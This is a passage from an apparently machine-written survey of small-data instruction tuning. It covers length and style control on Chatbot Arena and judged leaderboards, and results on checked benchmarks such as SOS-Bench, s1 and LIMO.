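| Llama 2 7B, math problems | LIMA model | – | 23.7 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B, poems | LIMA model | – | 22.9 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B, Python exercises | LIMA model | – | 16.9 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B, recipes | LIMA model | – | 14.6 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B, chess games | LIMA model | – | 2.1 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B, three rules | LIMA model | – | 24.4 | – | – |

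Even for one training set, Instruct-SkillMix, the effect of length control varied widely with the official instruct model it was compared against. Its lead shrank from more than 16 points to 3 for Gemma 2 9B but stayed near 20 for Llama 3 and Mistral.

The results are less favorable on tests with right answers. Llama 3 tuned on Instruct-SkillMix beat Meta's instruction-tuned version by 20 points on length-controlled win rate but trailed it by 25 on GSM8K. Compared with its own base model, it gained about one point on GSM8K and lost a fraction of a point on MMLU. Mistral's GSM8K score fell by six points. These results broadly fit the aim of Kaur and colleagues, who wanted to teach a model to "draw upon that inner knowledge and present it nicely". About half of AlpacaEval's instructions only ask for information, so a model can do well there without getting better at math.

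## Style control on Chatbot Arena

Style control on Chatbot Arena corrects people's votes for the effects of length and formatting. The length-controlled win rate similarly corrects a model judge's verdicts, but for length alone. Dubois and colleagues used the voting site to check that win rate.

Chatbot Arena has ranked few models tuned on a thousand examples. Its current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes per model and admit only publicly available first-party foundation models, so a research team's tuned copy of someone else's base model would not normally qualify. The votes therefore show how strongly readers respond to style, but very little about how good small-data models are.

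### From votes to scores

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the two models' names only after a visitor has voted, and later votes don't count.

Models face different opponents, so their plain win rates aren't comparable. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model m a strength β_m and predicts the chance that model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

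A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. A tie counts as half a win for each side, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes. Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, puts them on the Elo scale that Wu and Aji used.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the simplification of giving each model a single score. Using 1.8 million of the site's votes, they found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. They explain that voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order. But two models tuned from the same base model may also be near-copies, in which case a small difference in style could matter more between them than between unrelated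 models.

### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in August 2024. The method adds four features to the regression: the answer's length in tokens and its counts of headers, bold elements and lists.

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ_1·z_1 + γ_2·z_2 + γ_3·z_3 + γ_4·z_4)

Each z compares the two answers on one feature f:

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), rescaled to a standard deviation of 1

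Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens give 0.02 before rescaling if the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 if they have 20 and 40.

Each γ measures how strongly the votes depend on a feature, and the β terms are the style-controlled scores. Style control fits one set of γ coefficients for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each. Since the β terms already account for how often each model wins, the γ terms depend on comparisons in which a model wrote or formatted more than it usually does.

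| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With a length coefficient of 0.249, a one-standard-deviation advantage in relative length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or about 1.28. For two otherwise equal models, this raises the longer answer's win rate from 50% to about 56%, equivalent to 43 Elo points. The same advantage in lists raises the odds by only 3%. The length difference that one standard deviation represents depends on the votes. If the standard deviation were one third before rescaling, one answer would be twice as long as the other.

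LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor. The coefficient for lists more than triples when the regression omits length, probably because longer answers contain more lists, so the list coefficient then includes part of the effect of length.

### Which models moved

LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o-mini's rank and raised Claude's. The table shows ranks among all models on the site, with the last column restricted to a subset of hard prompts.

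| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |

Formatting mattered more than length for some models, even though length has the largest coefficient. Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when LMSYS controlled only for formatting, and two when it controlled only for length. Llama 3.1 405B's overall rank didn't change, although the post describes the model as rising substantially.

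These ranks exaggerate some of the differences. Five models shared sixth place before the correction, so a modest change in score could move one of them past several others. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout.

### Emoji and tone

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji count and tone to the style controls. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The coefficients for length (0.2381) and headers (0.0290) were close to the earlier ones. Emoji had almost no effect (−0.0039). Very positive answers gained slightly (0.0285), while neutral and negative ones lost slightly (−0.0258 and −0.0428).

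Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a much larger advantage than these coefficients imply. The 64% is not adjusted for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were, so much of the advantage may come from stronger or wordier models. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for a harsh tone.

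With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The Maverick case involved exploitation as well as voters' tastes. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators, who said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. They show that publishing only the best of many variants inflates a developer's score. Style control can remove the part of that gain due to the features it measures, but not the part due to luck or other traits voters like. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models in the ranking.

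### Scale's version

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) applies the same kind of regression to votes from users of the company's chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two answers side by side, one from the model they are already using and one from another model, without naming either model. The regression controls for length, the number of markdown elements and loading time.

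Before any correction, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. A 2,000-token gap is large, and the longer answers may also have been better. Controlling for all three features moved GPT-5 Chat from second place to first. The Gemini models, which wrote the longest answers, fell three places each, Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth.

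It made sense for Scale to control for formatting because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the API, which has little to do with how well they answered. When Scale controlled only for formatting, o3 rose from ninth to fifth, but with all three controls it was ninth again.

Controlling for loading time is harder to justify. Users tended to prefer the slower answer, and Scale suggests they associated a longer wait with more thorough work. But a model that reasons for longer may produce a better answer, and Scale found that Claude's extended thinking helped on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh.

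### Style control in 2026

Style control has been the default view of Arena's main ranking since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes it as using the original four features, so the standard version doesn't seem to include emoji or tone. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard returned to the plain Bradley-Terry score by default because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats, and added two terms to the regression to account for biases in those votes. One bias favors the left-hand answer, and the other favors models from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the chat.

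### When good answers are also well formatted

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. It did not set the style of the models' answers, and whatever makes an answer longer may also make it better. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation for a reasoning question. If models win more often on the prompts where they explain more, the regression attributes those wins to length and lowers the scores of models that usually explain a lot.

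Suppose two models split their votes evenly, but one writes answers that average one standard deviation longer. Style control puts the model with shorter answers about 43 points ahead, whether the extra text is padding or a useful explanation.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for signs of such over-correction in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers tended to have higher uncorrected ratings (correlation 0.60). This could mean that formatting wins votes or that better models format more.

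The researchers then compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. If formatting only misled voters, controlling for it should usually bring the ranking closer to these benchmarks. The table shows rank correlations. The last column also controls for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

| Benchmark | Models | No control | Formatting controlled | All features controlled |
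|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
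| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks. None of the differences is statistically clear, and the seven results aren't independent, since many of the same models appear in several rows. The results don't prove over-correction, but they don't support the idea that a style-controlled ranking measures ability better.

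Style control can still move individual models a long way in the rankings. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the corrected order more believable, but neither model was among the 38 matched to the Epoch index.

Zilinskas and colleagues also found that bold text mattered less in longer conversations. With all features controlled, an extra standard deviation of bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the user had sent one message, and by 3.1% when the user had sent several. Perhaps people rely less on layout once they have seen more of what each model can do. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Both LMSYS and the French researchers call for experiments that vary style at random. Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched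 pairs are closer to such an experiment than any of these votes.

### Effects that remain in the score

Style control can also remove too little. In the experiment by Huang, Wang and colleagues, ten AI agents each tuned the same base model, and people compared the resulting models with one another and with the instruct model from NVIDIA, which developed the base model. The agents then received the votes and trained their models further. The median answer from the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's style-controlled deficit against NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 points to 35.

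Sixty-one tokens is too few for many questions, so some of this gain was surely deserved. The rest may be an effect of length that the regression did not capture. The coefficients were unstable. The length coefficient rose from 0.169 in the first round of voting to 0.394 in the second, while the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 to about zero. Each round had only about 800 to 1,100 usable votes, too few to separate the effects of features that usually occur together.

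Arena's four features don't cover vocabulary variety or confidence. In the French votes, a one-standard-deviation increase in vocabulary variety raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, more than bold text did. Even the extended version of the regression measures how cheerful an answer is, not how certain it sounds, so a wrong answer in the assertive tone that misled Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers would keep its advantage.

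### A rough estimate for LIMA

Arena's length coefficient allows a rough check on LIMA's 63.5% win rate against Alpaca 65B with human judges. The lengths of those answers are unknown, but in Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter versions, the LIMA model's answers averaged 1,360 characters and the full-Alpaca model's averaged 586, a relative difference of (1,360 − 586) / (1,360 + 586), or about 0.40.

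If one standard deviation is one third on this scale, the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, and length alone would give LIMA a win rate of 57%. If it is one quarter, the win rate would be 60%. So length could account for roughly half to three quarters of LIMA's lead over 50%. The share could be higher, because crowd workers reading answers to other people's questions may favor longer answers more than Arena's visitors do. But some of length's effect would be legitimate, since Arena's coefficient includes the effect of any useful content in the longer answers.

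## Small and large tuning sets compared by right answers

Several studies have compared tuning sets of very different sizes on tests with answer keys, which show whether a model's answers are right. Length control and style control can't show this because they only adjust preferences. On these tests, results for small sets range from poor to excellent, depending on what the examples teach and how capable the model was before tuning.

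### Twelve tuning sets for one base model

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) tuned LLaMA-13B on each of 12 public datasets and on two mixtures of them. The smallest dataset had about 15,000 examples, so this isn't small-data tuning, but the comparison shows which kinds of data lead to a high win rate. The paper measured win rates on the first version of AlpacaEval and ran five tests with checkable answers, covering academic subjects (MMLU), math (GSM8K), reasoning puzzles, questions in 11 languages (TyDiQA) and coding.

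The table shows a selection of the results. The fifth column is the plain average of the five checked tests.

| Tuning set | Average training answer (tokens) | MMLU | GSM8K | Five checked tests | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 33.6 | – |
| Flan V2 (existing language tasks) | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 35.1 | 3.2% |
| CoT (short worked reasoning) | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 39.5 | 6.0% |
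| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 21.9% |
| Alpaca with GPT-4's answers | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 32.5 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 32.6 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 36.3 | 70.5% |
| Mixture of seven sets | – | 49.3 | 40.5 | 42.9 | 56.5% |

The worked-reasoning set raised the checked average more than any other single dataset, yet GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers only 6% of the time. Tuning on the Open Assistant answers, which people wrote from scratch, left the checked average slightly below the base model's, but the tuned model won 58.1% of its comparisons. It had an advantage in those comparisons because 188 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts came from Open Assistant's evaluation set.

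Training answers averaged more than 160 tokens in three of the 12 datasets, and the models tuned on them won between 58% and 71% of the time. Answers in each of the other nine averaged fewer than 92 tokens, and no model tuned on those datasets won more than 22% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate and the average number of unique tokens in its answers. They don't believe GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, and the correlation doesn't show that it was. Longer or less repetitive answers tend to have more unique tokens, and they can also be more informative. A model tuned on Flan V2 has learned to reply in a few words, which suits a quiz question but not a request for a travel plan. GPT-4's preference for answers with more unique tokens was therefore probably legitimate in part.

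In the published scores, the correlation between the win rate and the checked average across the 12 datasets is only about 0.28. Much of the disagreement comes from one test, TyDiQA, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.54. TyDiQA scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference, so extra words can lower the score. ChatGPT scored lower on it than the untuned LLaMA-30B. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in TyDiQA scores after tuning to a lack of multilingual data, but wordy answers may also have contributed.

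Wang and colleagues also asked 18 experts (researchers and students) whether individual answers were acceptable, meaning that they did what the user asked without significant errors or repetition. They compared a 65B model tuned on human-written data with a 7B model tuned on the seven-set mixture. The 7B model scored higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, by 48.6% to 43.4%. But the experts found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often, and it solved 60% of the GSM8K problems against the 7B model's 25%, a large difference in ability that GPT-4's preferences did not reflect.

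The datasets that GPT-4 rated highly did have benefits. ShareGPT, the Open Assistant data and Alpaca with GPT-4's answers gave the three best TruthfulQA scores among the single datasets and greatly reduced toxic output. ShareGPT also raised the MMLU score by seven points. This agrees with the gain Zheng and colleagues found and is evidence against Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion that broad imitation adds no knowledge.

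### Dataset size on 19 benchmarks

Feuer and colleagues, whose rewriting experiment showed how much a change of style could lower a model's score, built a larger set of checked tests called SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"). It combines 19 existing benchmarks, about 152,000 questions in all, and gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The world-knowledge score also includes math, coding and logic, so it measures general ability.

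Feuer and colleagues compared versions of the Llama 3 8B base model tuned on different datasets. The size of the dataset predicted all three checked scores better than the method used to select the examples, and instruction following improved most with size. Only scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, the benchmark with a model judge, did not follow this pattern. They present these results as evidence against Zhou and colleagues' claim that a small, carefully chosen set is enough.

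They also tested the effect of further preference training by running DPO on each of three tuned models with about 60,000 more examples.

| Tuning | Examples | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard (judged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mixture | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu mixture, then DPO | 390,000 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
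| Magpie, then DPO | 510,000 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 200,000 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 260,000 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

Preference training more than doubled the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score, from 18.0 to 40.8, while its world-knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. That fall is unlikely to be chance, because the margin of error on each world-knowledge score is only half a point. Instruction following rose by 1.9 points, well within its margin of 3.4, and safety rose by a clear five points. The model had therefore become safer and slightly less capable, though someone who saw only the judged score would have thought it had improved enormously.

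Preference rankings of other models also seem to agree with one another better than they agree with tests of right answers. Among eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between two preference rankings, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard's correlations with two collections of tests of right answers, LiveBench and HELM, were only 0.51 and 0.40, while those collections had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Eight models are too few for these figures to be precise.

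### Size, source and diversity

The finding about dataset size is harder to interpret because Feuer and colleagues compared whole datasets from different sources, and a dataset with more examples usually also has a wider range of prompts. Their table shows that size alone can't explain the scores. Magpie is the largest of the three starting datasets, but the Tulu mixture beat it on all three measures checked. UltraChat, less than half Magpie's size, beat it on instruction following and safety and nearly matched it on knowledge.

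A model tuned on a large dataset about one subject can score lower on that subject than a model tuned on general data. A model tuned on MetaMath, which has 400,000 math examples, scored 3.3% on the math tests, while one tuned on 106,000 general human-written examples scored 3.5%. Tuning on 2.8 million mostly coding-related examples gave 5.3% on coding, against 18.6% for a general collection of 4 million. Feuer and colleagues conclude that diversity matters as well as size, which seems right, but their comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

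The researchers trained their own Llama models for two passes through the data or 10,000 steps, whichever came first. A model tuned on a small set would also have had fewer training steps. Small sets often get more passes to make up for this, so the procedure may have put them at a disadvantage.

Scores based on checked answers also depend on details that have little to do with ability, such as the chat template, which is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. A Llama model tuned on the WizardLM data averaged 22.8 on LiveBench with one template and 12.5 with another. An effect this large could hide the difference between two tuning sets.

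Drawing the small set at random from the large one gives a fairer test of size, because the source and mix of tasks stay roughly constant. Jha and colleagues did this in the LIMIT study, and 30B models tuned on a random thousand examples did as well on average as those tuned on the full set. Feuer and colleagues found the opposite, so much of the apparent effect of size in their SOS-Bench comparison may come from differences in source and diversity. However, Jha and colleagues' sets were much smaller than the largest in SOS-Bench.

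### More examples of the same task

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied size within a single source, but trained and tested on the same kind of task. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as the dataset contained. They then fitted a power law to the scores:

P = a · D^(1/b)

P is the percentage score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. Using ten times as many examples multiplies the score by 10^(1/b), so a model gains less from extra data when b is larger. The last three columns are predictions for Llama 3 8B, calculated from the published constants.

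| Task | b | Effect of ten times as many examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K) | 7.66 | +35% | 35.5 | 48.0 | 62.4 (7,500) |
| Questions combining several facts | 7.77 | +34% | 20.9 | 28.1 | 31.9 (2,700) |
| Coding | 23.43 | +10% | 33.0 | 36.4 | 40.2 (10,000) |
| Following precise instructions | 11.90 | +21% | 45.7 | 55.5 | 63.5 (5,000) |

The third column gives relative gains. Going from 1,000 to 7,500 examples adds about 14 points in math, so 1,000 examples were not enough. Coding improves much less. The gain per example also shrinks quickly, with the first thousand math examples adding more than the next thousand would.

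The power law fits some results better than others. For the math model tuned on 1,000 examples, it predicts 48.0%, close to the measured 46.5%. For questions that combine several facts, it predicts 28.1%, but the researchers' thousand-example model scored 36%. That test had only 100 questions, so the gap could be mostly noise. Each curve has so few points that other formulas might fit about as well, but the scores were still rising well beyond a thousand examples.

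Memorized test questions probably don't explain the math result. Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the test on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, and saw the same trend.

Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, so the later gains came from the content of the answers. On math, GPT-4o also checked incorrect answers for arithmetic errors. These kept falling up to the full set, as did reasoning errors.

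The researchers add that the total number of mistakes followed reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors. For Llama 3 8B, the r² values (the share of variation in total mistakes that each error type explains) were 0.98 for reasoning and 0.93 for formatting on math, and 0.99 and 0.83 on the other task. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparison covers only four stages (before tuning, after 100 examples, after 1,000 and after the full set). GPT-4o also looked for reasoning errors only in answers already known to be wrong, so reasoning errors and total mistakes were bound to fall together. The early plateau in formatting errors is better evidence.

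Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning can add knowledge, which a strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis rules out. They collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended and tuned Llama 3 8B on them. The model answered 65% of direct questions about the events and 37% of questions that needed one more step, such as naming the father of a singer in the news. A copy tuned first on 2,700 examples of step-by-step question answering, none about these events, and then on the news answered 81% and 55%.

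When the prompt contained the relevant event, a model tuned on LIMA's thousand examples answered 48% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 71% for the model tuned on question answering. The second model's training data had almost exactly the same format as the test, which probably explains some of its lead.

### Competition math after a thousand examples

The best results for small-data tuning come from mathematics, where two studies in early 2025 used reasoning traces, the long working that some models write out before answering. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, on 1,000 questions with traces and answers from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. *LIMO* tuned the same model on 817 math problems with solutions from several sources.

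Both studies tested their models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose 30 problems are hard for strong high-school students. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has about a one in a thousand chance of being right, and a confident tone doesn't raise the score. The other tests in the table are MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

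| Study | Tuning set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | None beyond the starting model | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | s1's selection | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 | s1's selection, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1 | Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| s1 | DeepSeek's R1 distillation | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| LIMO | None beyond the starting model | – | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
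| LIMO | LIMO's selection | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| LIMO | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| LIMO | NuminaMath subset | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |

Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons when it answers a question. Muennighoff and colleagues took the Bespoke and DeepSeek scores from the developers' own reports.

The s1 model solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems without budget forcing, and the starting model solved 8. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in AIME scores mean little. The MATH500 results are more reliable. Tuning cut the share of wrong answers from 16% to about 7% in the s1 study and from about 21% to 5% in the LIMO study. These are large gains in accuracy from very few examples, and a judge's preference for length or style can't explain them because the answers were scored as right or wrong.

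The starting model's AIME score differs by ten points between the studies. LIMO averaged 16 attempts at each problem, sampled with some randomness, while s1 normally used a single attempt, choosing the most likely token at each step. Scores are therefore best compared within each study.

The LIMO model sometimes repeated itself at the end of a long answer, and in those cases the researchers extracted the "most likely final answer" for grading. They don't say that they did this for the other models. They used a language model to grade complicated expressions and a fixed rule to grade simple numerical answers such as AIME's. Neither the extraction nor the language-model grading seems likely to explain a 40-point gain on AIME.

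### Small sets against large ones

Whether small sets match large ones in these studies depends heavily on which large set is used for comparison. The LIMO paper emphasizes that its model beat models tuned on over a hundred times as much data. But one of those larger sets, NuminaMath, contains ordinary worked answers instead of long reasoning traces, and tuning on it made the starting model much worse. The 40.5-point improvement in the paper's abstract is LIMO's average lead over the NuminaMath-tuned model across ten tests. Its lead over the starting model was 22.9 points.

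OpenThoughts is a better comparison because the traces in its 114,000 examples come from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Yet the model tuned on it scored 80.6% on MATH500, barely above the starting model, and its score on elementary math problems fell from 56.7% to 39.0%. Bespoke-32B, tuned on 17,000 examples that also used R1 traces, scored 93.0% on MATH500. The OpenThoughts result may therefore reflect a poor training run or trouble with the answer format more than the value of the larger dataset.

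The model trained on the larger DeepSeek set had the best AIME score in the table, about 16 points above s1 and LIMO. The three models score nearly the same on MATH500, probably because all of them are close to the maximum. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could match the DeepSeek result.

They also ran the cleaner comparison, between their 1,000 selected examples and the full set of 59,000 they were chosen from. These runs capped the reasoning at about 30,000 tokens.

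| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety of subject | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| Full 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the selected thousand examples worked about as well as training on the full collection. On AIME, however, the 95% confidence interval ranges from the full set doing 13 points worse to 20 points better, so more data could still help substantially. On MATH500 the interval is only about two and a half points either way, which is much better evidence that the two sets are equivalent.

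Careful selection seems to have mattered more in this study than in Jha and colleagues', where a random thousand was enough. Training on the thousand longest traces gave the highest GPQA score, 59.6%, but the MATH500 score, 90.4%, was below that of the selected set. In the preference results, by contrast, choosing the longest answers had looked like a strong method.

### What the thousand examples relied on

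Both studies started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned and could solve about four-fifths of the MATH500 problems. The thousand examples therefore improved a capable assistant rather than creating one from a base model.

LIMO tested how much the starting model matters by tuning an older one, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. The older model has the same size and architecture as the newer one, but its pretraining data included less math and code, and of lower quality. After tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. Tuning on these examples evidently can't make up for what the starting model lacks, though the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of pretraining, because the two models also had different instruction tuning.

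The small sets also took a great deal of work to produce, so their size reflects the effort of the final training run much better than that of the whole project. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions and used Gemini to generate a trace for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, one of which was the model they planned to tune. They then sampled from the remaining 24,496 across subjects, favoring long traces. The LIMO researchers filtered tens of millions of problems down to 817, using several models to find the hard ones.

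Stronger models supplied much of the reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues tested s1's teacher, Gemini, on AIME, and it scored 60.0%, slightly above s1. LIMO's solutions came partly from human experts and partly from models, including DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had trained R1 by reinforcement learning on a large amount of data, so a small set of R1's traces passes on some of the results of that training.

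The examples were also long. Muennighoff and colleagues found that 74% of them exceeded 4,096 tokens. This implies at least 3 million tokens in total, more than four times the length of all LIMA's answers, a difference that example counts don't show.

Only 53.6% of the thousand traces were correct by the researchers' own grading, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each attempt with a reference solution. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. The model still improved, which suggests it learned a way of working more than particular facts or solutions. LIMO, by contrast, kept only solutions with correct answers. No one trained a model on the same set with and without the wrong traces, so it is unclear how much the errors hurt performance.

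### When form improves accuracy

Style and content are hard to separate in these results. LIMO sorted solutions to 500 problems into five quality levels, based on how well each was organized, how clearly it explained its steps and how often it checked its own work. Models tuned on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 higher on MATH500 than models tuned on the worst. The models tuned on the best level also wrote longer answers and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often. A preference judge might have rewarded some of these features for their appearance, but here they came with more right answers.

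In another experiment, the LIMO researchers had R1 solve three sets of 500 problems of differing difficulty and tuned the model on each set. Choosing harder problems raised the AIME score by 16 points, to 51.5%. The hardest set came from past AIME exams, so some of the gain may have come from practice on the same kind of question.

Length alone was less useful. In budget forcing, the software can stop the model from ending its reasoning and append the word "Wait", which often makes the model check its work. Doing this twice raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 53.3%, or one more problem, and GPQA from 57.6% to 59.6%. Blocking the ending twice without adding a word left AIME unchanged and lowered MATH500 from 93.0% to 90.2%. In Zhao and colleagues' test of length bias, forcing competing models to keep writing may likewise have made their answers worse.

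In a separate experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model on traces cut off at 4,096 tokens and another on complete ones. The first used about three times as many tokens on AIME and solved 30% of the problems, while the second solved 50%. Truncation left fewer complete answers in the first model's training data, so that model had less training in finishing an answer.

### Follow-up results

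Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1 in a later version, s1.1, which they describe as better. The share of correct traces rose to 63.0%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, notes that the s1.1 family covers several sizes of Qwen model. Using a different teacher makes it less likely that the original result depended on a peculiarity of Gemini, but the base models were still Qwen.

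The 2024 AIME took place before the release of Qwen2.5, so its problems could have been in that model's training data. The 2025 exam is a better check. According to the project's update log, *LIMO* scored 44.6% on it, about 12 points lower than on the 2024 exam. The 2025 problems may have been harder, or exposure to the 2024 problems during training may have raised the earlier score. Either way, 44.6% is a strong result for a model tuned on 817 examples. The researchers released a second version of the dataset and model in July 2025.

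*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents s1-32B as its own model, takes the result to show that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". The evidence fits that reading. Tuning also did more than make Qwen's answers more consistent, since a majority vote over 64 attempts per question did not bring the Qwen model without this tuning up to s1's accuracy. But Qwen's earlier instruction tuning may have taught it some of the reasoning that the thousand examples then brought out. A test on a base model with no instruction tuning would distinguish between these two explanations.

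Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of program length, which offers a way to reconcile these results with Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves. In their experiments with SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, models after further training could reach the same strong performance with much shorter programs than pretrained models needed. On this account, pretraining can make a high score possible, but making it easy to reach still takes a lot of tuning. A few hundred traces may be enough for one model and task, while many thousands of examples may still help with another.
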